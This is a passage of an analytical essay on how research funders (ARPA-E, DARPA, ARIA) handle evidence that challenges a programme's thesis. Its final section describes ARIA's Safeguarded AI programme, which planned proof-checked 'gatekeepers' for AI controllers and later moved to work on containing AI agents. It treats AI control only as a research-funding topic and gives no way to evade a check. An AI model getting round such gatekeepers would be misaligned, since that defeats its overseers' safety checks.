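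An earlier count is close to the lower figure and also includes projects that were still running. ARPA–E's acting director, Cheryl Martin, said in Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* (2014) that the agency had terminated 18 of the 362 projects it had funded so far, or 5%, and that many others had changed their objectives.

All but three of the terminated projects were rated red at the end, compared with a much smaller share of the projects that ran to full term. The National Academies committee thinks this is probably because most terminations follow missed milestones. That is a sensible reading, but the link is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the manager who recommends a termination also gives the rating. A manager who has decided to stop a team, for whatever reason, would probably mark it red first. The three exceptions might be more informative.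 Those teams could have run into business problems, such as a change in company strategy, or fallen out with the manager while meeting their milestones.

Most red ratings did not lead to a termination. Finished projects in ARPA-E's targeted programs lasted 2.7 years on average, so 234 projects of that length would have received about 2,500 quarterly ratings, about 180 of them red. If 22 of those were the last rating before a termination, the agency stopped a project after roughly one red quarter in eight. This rough estimate suggests that managers had considerable discretion over which struggling teams to keep.

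A termination alone reveals little, as the SWITCHES program shows. SWITCHES funded 14 projects to make electronic switches for high-power equipment from materials other than silicon. Eleven used gallium nitride, two used diamond and one used silicon carbide. The agency cancelled two projects within two years, which the National Academies committee took as a sign of "robust and active oversight". The committee doesn't identify them in its account of the program, but only two projects in its list have an end date as early as 2015, and both were attempts to grow better gallium nitride crystals. If those were the cancelled ones, nine other teams were still working with the same material. The manager was clearly willing to stop a team, but could still have had complete confidence in gallium nitride.

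### Rewritten milestones

Managers changed milestones far more often than they ended projects. At least 45% of projects had a milestone created or deleted. In 17% of projects this happened in at least one of every four quarters measured, or about once a year, and in the other 28% less often. The true share is probably higher than 45%, because the agency's database does not separately record changes to a milestone's target or due date. If a manager lowered a target from 300 to 250 without creating or deleting an entry, the project would appear unchanged.

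Most of these changes are probably good management. When a team misses a milestone, the manager and the team try to work out why, and if the target was too ambitious, they may lower, postpone or drop it. When a team meets its milestones easily, the manager may make the later ones harder. The National Academies committee heard that managers try to understand what a team has learned, not just check whether it met a milestone. A challenger should do well under such a manager, because showing that a target makes no sense is a way of learning something.

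A program manager who can change milestones can also steer a team away from an unwelcome question, and ARPA-E did not systematically record why milestones changed. Goldstein and Kearney found that milestone changes were correlated with project ratings, but the National Academies report says it is hard to tell whether one causes the other. Deleting a missed milestone can turn a project's rating from red to green even if nothing has changed in the laboratory. This may explain some of the 5% of red projects that were green a quarter later.

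### Why agencies want the power to stop projects

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney treat the manager's powers as real options, which are rights to change an investment after learning more about it. ARPA-E can abandon a project, or shrink or extend its budget or timeline.

The right to stop a project early can make it worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be. Say a project costs $3 million and has a 20% chance of producing something worth $10 million. If the agency has to pay for all of it, it loses $1 million on average. But suppose the first $1 million pays for a test that reveals whether the project will work, and the agency spends the other $2 million only if it will. Then the agency gains $0.6 million on average. This gain depends on stopping the right projects. If managers wrongly stopped one good project in three, because its early results were inconvenient or for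 any other reason, the average gain would fall to less than $0.1 million.

Goldstein and Kearney found that staff respond more to poor performance than to strong performance. This is hard to interpret because, when managers give the ratings, performance is difficult to separate from the manager's opinion of it. Responding to poor performance also doesn't necessarily mean cutting a team, and a team in trouble may well have received more time. In the 165 finished projects that Goldstein and Kearney studied for their later paper on selection, the average length grew from 2.2 years at the start to 2.7 at the end, and the average budget grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

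Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The comparison accounts for size because smaller projects would be expected to produce less anyway. A project cut from three years to two did worse than one that took two years without being cut, so managers seem to have picked out teams that were less productive.

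There are two problems with using this as evidence that managers cut teams only for failing. A team that planned for three years may have left its papers and patent applications to the third, so the cut itself could explain some of the shortfall. A challenger might also produce less of what the agency counts even if its work is excellent. For example, a team that discovers that a type of membrane always clogs is unlikely to patent the finding or start a company based on it. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive. That may be true of the whole portfolio even if managers treated a few challengers unfairly.

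### When disagreement looks like failure

Nobody coded these records to show whether a project's results contradicted the thesis. Managers also help define failure. The law requires them to recommend ending projects that, in the National Academies' words, "fail to meet expectations", and those expectations are milestones based on the program's targets. A project that challenges the targets can therefore be recorded as having failed to reach them.

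A hypothetical manager, Novak, runs a program on batteries that store solar power for use at night. Novak's aim is cheap stored electricity, and the thesis is that the way to achieve it is making batteries cheaper to build. Every team must cut the cost to $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity by month 18.

In month 9, a university team notices that the cheapest designs wear out quickly. After six more months of testing, it finds that batteries built for $100 last about 1,000 charges, while a sturdier $150 design lasts 5,000. Ignoring interest and energy losses, the $100 battery stores electricity for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour over its life and the $150 battery for 3 cents. The team has found a much better way to reach Novak's aim and has shown that the program's target selects the wrong batteries.

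In month 18, the university team's battery still costs $150, so Novak rates the project red for missing a major milestone. A start-up in the same program has built a battery for $98 that lasts 1,000 charges, and Novak rates that project green. Both ratings are correct under the agency's definitions, and Novak can give them without being dishonest or even annoyed.

Novak's next decision would show whether Novak had accepted the evidence, but the database might not. If Novak replaces the milestone with one for lifetime cost, the database will show a deletion and a creation, just as it would if Novak were easing the target for a weak team. If Novak keeps the milestone and recommends ending the project two quarters later, the database will show one more termination after missed milestones. If Novak lets the project run out and funds only the start-up in the next phase, the database will show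 that the university team's project finished on time with a poor rating.

Novak also has a fair reason to be wary, because teams that miss a target have a motive to dispute it, and a manager who accepted every such argument could never enforce a target. Another company in the program has a $150 battery that lasts only 1,000 charges, and it too argues that cost was the wrong target. This company and the university team look identical in the database. Someone would have to read their reports to see that only the university team had evidence for its argument.

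Managers could also be biased in favor of challengers. A manager who enjoys an argument, or wants to look open-minded, might give a challenger more time than its results deserve. The records don't show whether managers did this or whether they punished challengers.

### A study that would answer the question

A researcher would need to measure disagreement and progress separately, without relying on the manager for either. ARPA-E's proposals and quarterly reports would be a good place to start. The agency has given researchers access to confidential records before. Goldstein and Kearney compiled the data for their paper on selection during two visits to ARPA-E and removed identifying details before taking it off the premises. According to the National Academies, the SWITCHES program carefully documented its milestone changes, so the reasons missing from the agency's database may survive in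 some programs' files.

People who know the field but have no connection to the agency would read each report without seeing the manager's ratings or how the project ended. They would note whether the results cast doubt on the team's own project, the program's route, its targets or its aim. Two people would read each report so that the researchers could check how often they agreed. Goldstein and Kearney counted words such as "creative" and "risky" in reviewers' comments and subtracted phrases such as "not novel". Counting words wouldn't be enough here, because a report can undermine a thesis without using any particular word.

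The readers would also need to tell evidence from excuses. Timing is one clue, because a team that questions a target before missing it is more credible than one that questions it afterwards. In the invented program, the university team raised its concern in month 9, six months before it had results and nine months before the deadline.

A second group of experts would judge technical progress from test data. They should credit a team for what it had learned as well as for the milestones it had met, or else they would repeat Novak's mistake. The researchers could then compare projects in the same program, at the same age and with the same progress, using an equation such as:

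chance of a cut = program and age effects + *a* × progress + *b* × challenge + *c* × challenge × founder

Here "challenge" is 1 if the readers found that the results cast doubt on the route, targets or aim, and 0 otherwise, and "founder" is 1 if the manager in charge wrote the thesis. The age effects would also have to account for founders tending to be in charge early on. If *b* is 2 percentage points and *c* is 6, a challenger is 2 points more likely than an equally successful supporter to face a cut under a successor, and 8 points more likely under the founder. The extra 6 points would be evidence that authorship matters, beyond any general dislike of awkward teams. ARPA-E's records suit this comparison because most of its projects changed manager at least once.

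Terminations alone would be too rare to show whether performers are cut for failing or for disagreeing. If 47 of the 234 finished projects were challengers and they accounted for 8 of the 25 terminations, their termination rate would be 17%, compared with 9% for the others. With so few cases, that difference would not be statistically significant. Outcomes that vary every quarter, such as ratings, budgets and milestones, would be more useful. The study could test, for instance, whether managers gave challengers a worse colour than the independent experts would have, and whether red challengers took longer than other red projects to return to yellow.

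To study selection, the readers would code concept papers as well as full proposals, and compare challengers with other applicants of similar technical quality. Reviewers' scores would be a poor measure of that quality, because reviewers judge a proposal partly by how well it serves the program's goals. No archive would include the researchers who read the call, disagreed with it and didn't apply.

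Teams that depend on the manager may also tone down their reports, so readers could miss the disagreements most likely to cause trouble. Comparing what teams told the manager with what they published after their funding ended could help detect this. A researcher could find those publications by searching for award numbers, as Goldstein and Kearney did for ARPA-E projects. Confidential interviews with former performers would also help, though people who have lost funding may be quick to believe they lost it for being right.

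Finally, the researchers would need to track whether the manager's thesis changed after each cut. A manager can reasonably end a challenger's project once its work is done. If Novak ended the university team's project and then changed the target for every other team, the equation would still count the team as a cut challenger, even though Novak had listened. If Novak ended the project and kept the $100 target without testing whether the team was right, the cut would look much more like lock-in.

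## DARPA programs whose premise was challenged

Nobody has carried out that study, but the records of three DARPA programs are detailed enough to show what managers did when evidence went against a thesis. Joshua Elliott replaced a program's main technology partway through. A 1970s speech program met its targets with a system that differed from the design its planners had favoured. In the early 2000s, DARPA kept funding work on an exotic nuclear material after two experiments had failed to find the effect the work depended on.

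These cases are included because they were documented, so they show what can happen at DARPA but not how often. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, warn that the agency publicises its successes more than its failures and that its well-known programs may differ systematically from the rest. The nuclear program is an exception to the first point, since it became famous after one of its critics talked to a journalist.

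### Elliott's switch to a language model

One of Elliott's programs aimed to help analysts work out what causes what. Over four years, Elliott spent $10 million to $12 million on older methods of processing language and on knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items. After large language models arrived, Elliott "ripped out" the custom-built software and replaced it with a language model given extra training for the task. Elliott told Statecraft that, on the first attempt, the new system could answer causal questions as well as the old one, and in some cases a lot better.

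Elliott changed his approach but kept the same goal. He calls this kind of pivot a type of failure, but says the premise was sound when he pitched it. He thinks his mistake was not foreseeing how quickly the rest of the field would make the work unnecessary.

The change was unusually easy to make. The evidence came from outside the program, so no performer had to risk its funding by telling the manager the approach was outdated. Elliott could compare the two systems by asking them similar questions. The replacement already existed and worked almost at once, so even a manager close to leaving would have had time to benefit from it. Because the new models surprised most people, abandoning the old methods did not suggest that Elliott had judged them poorly.

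Elliott's account leaves out the details that would matter most in judging whether there was any lock-in: when he first suspected that language models would do better, how long he waited after that, what happened to the teams that had built the old software, and whether any of them had suggested the switch earlier. The story also comes only from Elliott, who had by then left DARPA and had little to lose by admitting the mistake.

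### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971, ARPA (now DARPA) began a five-year program to build computers that could understand sentences spoken without pauses between words. Bill Woods, who worked on it at the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), explained its origins in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). ARPA asked a group of experts whether they could build a system in three years that knew 10,000 words and understood any speaker, in real time and with background noise. After a couple of days, the experts said no, but they thought they had a good chance of meeting easier targets in five years.

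Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the targets proposed for speech-understanding systems. A system had to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary from many speakers, on a limited task with a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It could use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. Builders were free to choose how to meet these targets.

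However, the study group, chaired by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, did favor one approach. It recommended combining many kinds of knowledge, from the acoustics of single sounds up to grammar and meaning. Early experiments supported this. Researchers asked people to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. Without using grammar or meaning, people made errors about 25% of the time, even though they could give several possible answers for a sound. In a second experiment, they could search a vocabulary by computer and use their own sense of which words belonged together, and they identified 96% of the words.

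Carnegie Mellon's first system, Hearsay-I, followed this advice closely. Its separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning proposed and tested guesses, which they shared through a common data store called a blackboard. A doctoral student named Baker then built Dragon, which instead combined all of its knowledge in one large network. Every path through the network was an allowed pronunciation of an allowed sentence, and Dragon searched all the paths for the one that best matched the sound. It made fewer errors than Hearsay-I but ran 5 to 10 times slower.

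Another doctoral student, Lowerre, worked with Reddy on a successor called Harpy. It kept Dragon's single network but followed only the paths close to the best one so far, a technique now called beam search. Meanwhile, most of the group was working on Hearsay-II, an improved version of the original design with separate modules.

| Carnegie Mellon system | Design | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I (1972) | Separate modules | 69% of sentences, averaged over many tasks |
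| Dragon (1974) | One network, all paths searched | 51% of sentences, averaged over many tasks |
| Harpy (1976) | One network, only the best paths searched | 5% of meanings, 1,011-word vocabulary |
| Hearsay-II (1976) | Separate modules | 16% of meanings with Harpy's grammar, 26% with a more complex one |

Harpy made fewer errors than the target allowed and ran about ten times faster than the experts had required. Reddy describes Hearsay-II's accuracy as similar, but with the same grammar it made about three times as many errors of meaning, even though it was tested on sentences from its own training data.

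The other teams did less well. At the end of the program in October 1976, BBN's system understood about half of its test sentences. This result is not strictly comparable with Harpy's, because BBN's users asked about travel budgets while Carnegie Mellon's searched for documents. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built a third system together. *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, Paxton and colleagues, 1976) reports that SDC's computer was taken away just after the system started working. SRI's researchers had one week to collect data on the acoustic parts and later had to simulate them to test the rest.

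### Whether the favoured approach lost

Harpy shows that a performer could win with a design other than the one the planners had in mind, but it challenged only part of their thesis. It kept the study group's main idea, which was to use vocabulary and grammar to make sense of ambiguous sounds, and dropped only the arrangement of separate modules that Hearsay had built around that idea.

Harpy also benefited from the experts' targets, which allowed the small, predefined grammar its network relied on. Reddy acknowledges that the design did not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, although he expected that changing how it stored knowledge would solve this. Hearsay-II's builders wanted it to handle sentences that didn't fit any predefined grammar. A manager who cared most about ordinary conversation could therefore have had good reasons to prefer Hearsay-II, despite its worse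 score.

ARPA didn't have to pick a dissenter to fund, either, because Carnegie Mellon was pursuing both designs. Reddy describes this as a deliberate strategy of building several throwaway systems and following a few promising approaches in parallel. The laboratory had a big contract and was in the same university as the chair of the study group, so it could let doctoral students try something else. A smaller team proposing only Harpy might have found it harder to get into the program.

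The program's midterm review in 1973 reduced the number of separate projects. That year, BBN demonstrated its system to the executive committee of the program's steering committee, so outside experts as well as ARPA's staff saw the results. After the review, SRI and SDC combined their projects, with SRI responsible for grammar, meaning and overall control, and SDC for the acoustics. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory published an account of its own speech system in 1974 but had no speaker at ARPA's November 1975 workshop, where BBN, Carnegie Mellon and the SRI–SDC partnership described theirs.

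Walker and colleagues don't explain in their history why the reviewers wanted a merger. SRI's own system had processed 71 utterances with an accuracy above 60%, so it wasn't an obvious failure. The merger probably wasn't a punishment for disagreeing, since SRI specialised in grammar, meaning and context, the kinds of knowledge the study group had wanted more of.

Meeting the targets did not keep the program going. At the 1975 workshop, ten months before Harpy's first demonstration, Major Carlstrom of ARPA had already said that the program would end in another year and that the agency would probably find it hard to fund speech research at the same level. But Reddy's group did not suffer for its independence. According to Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, the robotics institute Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon later took over much of DARPA's work on self-driving vehicles.

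The program is only a partial test of whether authors cling to a thesis, because it had no single author. ARPA's Lawrence Roberts had the intuition that speech would be valuable, the study group wrote the targets, and Carlstrom represented the program by 1975. So nobody at ARPA had much personal reason to care whether the winning system used modules or a network.

### The hafnium program

Critics of the hafnium program challenged its goal as well as its method. A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus in a high-energy state. In one isomer of hafnium, each nucleus stores 2.45 million electronvolts (MeV) and releases this energy as gamma rays, but so slowly that half of the nuclei remain in that state after 31 years. According to estimates in Science & Technology Review (2005), a gram of the pure isomer could release more energy than 200 kilograms of TNT if someone found a way to speed up the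 decay.

Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas reported in 1999 that his group had used a dental X-ray machine to make hafnium emit more gamma rays. The number of gamma rays at two energies rose by a few per cent, which was less than three standard deviations above the background. Within weeks, three groups of physicists pointed out that the result required hafnium to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than nuclear theory predicted.

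DARPA's program had three goals, according to the American Institute of Physics: to find out whether X-rays could trigger a release of more than 50 times the energy put in, to identify an affordable way to produce the isomer, and to develop the physics of a chain reaction. The last two were pointless unless X-rays could trigger that release.

It is unclear how much of this thesis came from the program's manager, Martin Stickley. Zimmerman, in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, calls Stickley an early believer in isomers, but the scientific claim was Collins's. Cheney and Van Atta also say that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, had an unusually strong influence on programs that began between 2001 and 2008. The program could have persisted mainly because of Stickley, Collins or Tether.

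### The tests and the replies

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who advised the US government on arms control, distrusted the claim and asked JASON, an independent group of senior scientists, to review it. The panel found the result implausible and the experiment "inconclusive, at best", according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). It recommended a decisive test at a synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays.

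Scientists from the Argonne, Los Alamos and Livermore national laboratories tried to verify Collins's finding in a test at Argonne, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State*. They used a beam about 100,000 times as intense as Collins's, but reported in 2001 that the hafnium had decayed no faster than usual.

Collins objected that his later work put the trigger below 20,000 electronvolts (20 keV), and that aluminium in Argonne's target would have blocked X-rays that weak. The objection was reasonable, and the Argonne team responded by replacing the aluminium mixture with thin layers of hafnium on beryllium, which made the test sensitive down to 4 keV. In 2002 they again found nothing. Collins then said that the new target contained too little of the isomer. Argonne National Laboratory's *High-Precision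 and High-Sensitivity Experiments* describes the work as debunking the claims.

Objections like these weaken the evidence from a negative result but don't eliminate it. Suppose a manager initially gave the effect a 5% chance of being real, and gave each Argonne experiment a 50% chance of detecting it if it was. After two negative results, the manager should put the chance that the effect is real at about 1.3%.

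The supporters also had some positive evidence. In early 2002, Collins's group reported results from SPring-8, a synchrotron in Japan, where gamma rays increased by four standard deviations just above 9.56 keV, the energy needed to knock an electron out of one of hafnium's inner shells. The group suggested that electrons were passing energy to the nucleus. The physicists who criticised the 1999 paper had left open a possibility of this kind. But the theorist Evgenii Tkalya calculated that the mechanism was far too weak. James Carroll, who had left Collins's group, ran several experiments with new collaborators and found no effect. In September 2002, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which the Pentagon had asked for a review, concluded that the 1999 paper should never have passed peer review.

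Even if Collins was right, triggering a decay would take more energy than it released. The Japanese data suggested that about one in 600 of the X-rays that knocked out an inner electron also set off a decay. At 9.56 keV each, 600 X-rays carry 5.7 MeV, more than twice the 2.45 MeV that one decay releases. The release appears more than enough to meet DARPA's first goal if only the successful X-ray is counted, since it is some 256 times that X-ray's energy. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, assumed that only half of the hafnium in the target would be the isomer, and estimated that recovering 2.45 MeV would take 16 MeV of X-rays. He also calculated that a chain reaction, which a bomb would need, was impossible, because the gamma rays would lose too much energy before they could trigger other nuclei.

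### How DARPA treated the critics

At the end of 2002, after both Argonne experiments and the two reviews, DARPA set up a panel to study how to make the isomer in bulk. The panel considered a powerful new accelerator, and then had to work out how to separate the isomer from ordinary hafnium. The two differ in mass by less than a thousandth of the difference used to separate the two main forms of uranium.

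Herrmannsfeldt, a member of this panel, begged its chair, Ehsan Khan, before the first meeting in May 2003 to invite someone from the Argonne team as well as Collins, so that the panel could weigh the evidence for triggering before discussing production. Khan refused because it would be "too disruptive". At the meeting, Collins told the panel that Argonne's work had no merit.

In August, Herrmannsfeldt and four other panel members wrote to Khan and Stickley asking for a quick independent review of the evidence. Several prominent physicists outside the panel supported the letter. Stickley replied in January 2004 by sending the critics a paper by Collins with newer and more striking data from Japan and urging them to study it. The critics thought the paper lacked essential details, such as how Collins had chosen the baseline for measuring the increase. By May, DARPA had not arranged a review.

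The best defence of the program is that DARPA exists to back ideas that most experts doubt, as they had doubted Fisher's formal methods. Triggering, if real, would be important enough to justify paying for several tests, even if success was unlikely. Studying production at the same time could save years, and a panel costs little compared with an accelerator.

That argument justifies more experiments, but not keeping the Argonne team away from the panel. A review would have cost little and could have helped the program if Collins was right. A manager who was equally hopeful about isomers but had no stake in the program would probably have agreed to one. The refusal is therefore the clearest sign of lock-in across the three cases, although the record doesn't show whether it came from Stickley, Khan or people above them.

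In spring 2004 DARPA cut the program's two-year budget of $30 million roughly in half, and Tether's spokesperson said that the year's work would now consist only of experiments to prove the concept. Physics Today suggests that the growing criticism may have been the reason. The change put experiments ahead of production, as the critics wanted, but the program's supporters would still judge the evidence.

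The House and Senate armed services committees recommended against funding the program in the next year's budget. According to Zimmerman, Congress banned Pentagon spending on isomers within months of a *Washington Post Magazine* cover story by Sharon Weinberger, the journalist he had told about the program.

Zimmerman says the work then continued with money from the Department of Energy, which planned a new test at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The organisers invited critics to comment on the design, provided the critics agreed to accept a positive result if their suggestions were followed. Zimmerman asked for a comparison with ordinary hafnium and for controls to keep the experimenters from knowing which sample they were measuring. The organisers rejected both ideas. Collins had also refused to run a test with ordinary hafnium, according to a book review on the website Fourmilab. Khan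 later wrote that the Brookhaven test had been very successful, but Zimmerman knew of no published results. Zimmerman campaigned against the program for years, so his account of its last stage warrants more caution than the published experiments.

The critics don't seem to have suffered much. Herrmannsfeldt was still on the panel a year after the first meeting, and Carroll chaired a conference session on isomers. Tether ended DARPA's long-standing sponsorship of JASON in 2002, but that was three years after the hafnium review began, and Physics Today does not connect the two.

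### What made the difference

In these programs, a challenger's independence mattered less than whether anyone had agreed in advance on what would settle the dispute. The critics of hafnium were eminent, well informed and mostly independent of the program's funding, but they could not get the Argonne results onto the panel's agenda. The speech researchers depended on ARPA for their funding, yet two doctoral students overturned the favoured design. ARPA could judge Harpy by whether it misunderstood fewer than 10% of sentences, even if no one there liked how it worked. The hafnium program also had a numerical goal, but no agreed experiment whose failure would end the program. Even at Brookhaven, the critics had to promise to accept a positive result, and Zimmerman mentions no matching promise from the supporters to give up after a negative one.

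The managers also had different alternatives. Elliott could switch to a language model, and ARPA could celebrate Harpy instead of Hearsay-II, so the program still delivered something. Nobody was offering another way to release hafnium's energy, so Stickley could accept the criticism only by closing the program. Anyone in charge would have had the same reason to carry on, whether or not they had written the thesis, as with the drug companies with only one product.

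These cases offer little support for the idea that managers become locked into a thesis because they wrote it. Elliott is the only one of these managers who clearly wrote his program's thesis, and he readily gave up the route it proposed, at least by his own account. The strongest resistance to changing course was in a program whose idea came from a performer and in which the director may have had a large say.

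None of the cases shows DARPA cutting a performer for disagreeing. The hafnium critics were not performers, and the reasons for merging the speech teams are unknown. But a later DARPA program shows how easily such a cut could go unnoticed. In the 1980s, the agency funded research on computer vision for a self-driving vehicle in two phases. Gilliam quotes the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who write that this let DARPA drop "recalcitrant or underperforming contractors" after two years. Their phrase groups teams that wouldn't cooperate with teams that couldn't deliver. DARPA also dropped the vehicle's main contractor, Martin Marietta, which had met its milestones by finding ways to pass the agreed tests with as little new technology as possible. That was probably a good decision, but it required a manager to judge whether a team shared the program's purpose. A manager could use the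 same freedom to drop a team that had good reasons to doubt that purpose.

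## How the Safeguarded AI thesis changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a more direct test of the effect of authorship than the DARPA cases, because one manager wrote its thesis and ARIA has published both that thesis and its replacement. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", led the £59 million programme for almost three years. In late 2025 and early 2026, ARIA cancelled two large parts of the original plan and put more money into the third.

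### What Dalrymple proposed

Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that mathematical models and proofs could let AI run critical systems, such as power grids, with a numerical guarantee of safety. Demonstrating this would help build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only with such checks.

Developers usually test an AI model by asking it many questions or by having skilled people try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple objected that such tests can find a danger but can't rule one out, because nobody can try everything. He wanted a limit that holds in every condition the system might plausibly face:

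for every condition *C* in the set *I*, the chance of an unsafe outcome ≤ *p*

One example in the thesis sets the limit at 1 in 10,000. It counts only harm to people who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing.

Dalrymple called the check a "gatekeeper". For a power grid, engineers and AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as harm, with people auditing every change. AI would then train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that the controller stays within the agreed limit. The controller could run the grid only if a small, simple program confirmed that the proof was valid, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

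The programme had three technical areas, and Dalrymple gave each one a common doubt to answer.

| Area in 2024 | Task | Doubt it was meant to answer |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 Scaffolding | Build the language, software and interfaces for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world |
| TA2 Machine Learning | Adapt AI to write the models, find the proofs and train controllers that can pass the check | AI that meets such a specification could not compete |
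| TA3 Applications | Get an organisation to use the result in practice | The economy would adopt ordinary AI instead |

Dalrymple's largest hope was for a political agreement among rival AI developers to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple found that such an agreement could be stable, meaning that no single party would gain by leaving, under two conditions. The world would have to be able to make itself safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years, and safeguarded AI would have to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

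He also wrote that the programme would be valuable if any one of the three areas succeeded. That is a sensible way to plan risky research, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since two areas could fail and ARIA could still count the programme as worthwhile.

### The changes in order

Dalrymple adjusted the plan soon after publishing it. After some feedback about whether the tools would be useful in practice, he moved the first call for teams to work on applications from last place to second. He also warned that the machine-learning area might change, and said it was an open question whether the area would attract strong enough participants in the UK.

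For that area, ARIA planned a single £18 million grant, about 30% of the programme's budget. The grant would go to a non-profit with strong security, because the work could also help people misuse AI. According to the account of past calls in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a first phase funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA's call for the main grant, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), is dated 25 June 2025.

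By the end of November, ARIA had stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon be available without it.

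The decision came out of a conversation between Dalrymple, ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist. Dalrymple said he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could abandon the process so close to the application deadline, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive at the time.

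ARIA next cancelled the planned second phase of applications, which would have used AI in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment. It announced this in early 2026, apparently before the change of manager. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Gatekeepers were supposed to offer a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but they protect people much less if anyone can get a dangerous model without going through a gatekeeper. The first-phase projects continued to their planned end dates.

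Ammann had taken over the programme from Dalrymple by 30 April 2026 and signed a public letter as Programme Director in mid-2026. ARIA says that Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside Dalrymple, and that Dalrymple decided to become its technical adviser, the role ARIA's programme page lists for him.

In May, Ammann set out a second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. It attributes the new direction to AI having advanced faster than expected and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers having become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also renumbered the technical areas, so TA2, formerly machine learning, now means applications.

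ARIA followed with a call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on 20 May. It offered £20 million for three to six teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and for one team to attack the results. ARIA later announced eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices, and kept the call open for more building teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as one cut-off. Projects have to finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that succeeded in that round would have about a year at most.

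Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive during these changes. Both Dalrymple and Ammann cite HACMS, the program she ran at DARPA, as evidence that the new direction can work. But the timing doesn't show that Fisher caused the change. Her predecessor approved the first cancellation, and Dalrymple was already proposing a formally verified firewall while Fisher was still the incoming chief executive.

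### What ARIA dropped, kept and enlarged

| | Part of the programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Machine-learning organisation | ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18 million to tooling |
| Dropped | Second phase of cyber-physical applications | ARIA cancelled the call |
| Dropped | Consensus on gatekeepers as the main path to impact | Ammann turned to societal resilience instead |
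| Kept | First-phase application projects | They run to their planned end dates |
| Kept | A common mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs | Ammann still bets on category theory |
| Enlarged | The toolkit | It now also covers software, hardware, systems of many AI agents and more informal knowledge |
| Added | Cybersecurity | Eight projects receive £22 million |

Dalrymple's 2024 list of possible applications did not include cybersecurity. The proofs in the first thesis were meant to check an AI controller before it acted in the world, while the cybersecurity teams mostly use AI to help build software and then prove things about the software. Ammann hopes to return to the original kind of application, in areas such as energy and transport, as the tools improve.

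### Giving up the aim and keeping the route

Dalrymple can be read as a founder who gave up major parts of his own thesis within his term, which is supposedly hard for the person who wrote it. He had publicly committed nearly a third of the budget to the machine-learning organisation and invited people to apply. He then said openly that he had misjudged the pace of AI, and dropped the organisation before it had produced any bad results. Joshua Elliott did something similar at DARPA when language models overtook his program's software.

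The change can also be read as a founder moving money into the part he believed in most. In 2025, ARIA had advertised £14.2 million for the toolkit's software and interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), so another £18 million more than doubled that amount. When ARIA announced the change, it said that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged".

The mathematics in the two theses supports the second reading. Both call for a "meta-ontology", a general framework in which people can express many different modelling languages. The framework is meant to cover continuous physical systems as well as step-by-step software, and to represent uncertainty even where nobody can put a probability on it. Both theses also set the same technical condition on the range of states a model may have. Ammann's thesis is explicitly a bet on "categorical and diagrammatic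 foundations". Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes structures by how they relate and combine, so it might let engineers join a model of a power grid to a model of an epidemic.

The change in the programme's aim fits the first reading. In 2024, the goal was to show that the whole gatekeeper workflow could safeguard many uses of AI, and the toolkit was one of three things this required. By the handover, ARIA was calling the toolkit itself the "core mission". So the programme kept its mathematical approach but lowered its aim, while Elliott changed his approach to pursue the same aim. ARIA's statement that its conviction was unchanged is true only if the vision means mathematical assurance in general, not the hope that developers would agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

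It is also unclear how much of the aim Dalrymple gave up while he was in charge. The machine-learning decision was certainly his, and the cancellation of the second applications phase probably was too, but Ammann's thesis set aside the plan for consensus.

### Whether the news also counted against the toolkit

The progress that made the machine-learning organisation unnecessary may have made the toolkit more useful, because tools for stating and checking proofs become more useful as AI gets better at finding proofs. A manager who was as hopeful as Dalrymple but had not written the thesis might well have moved the money to the same place.

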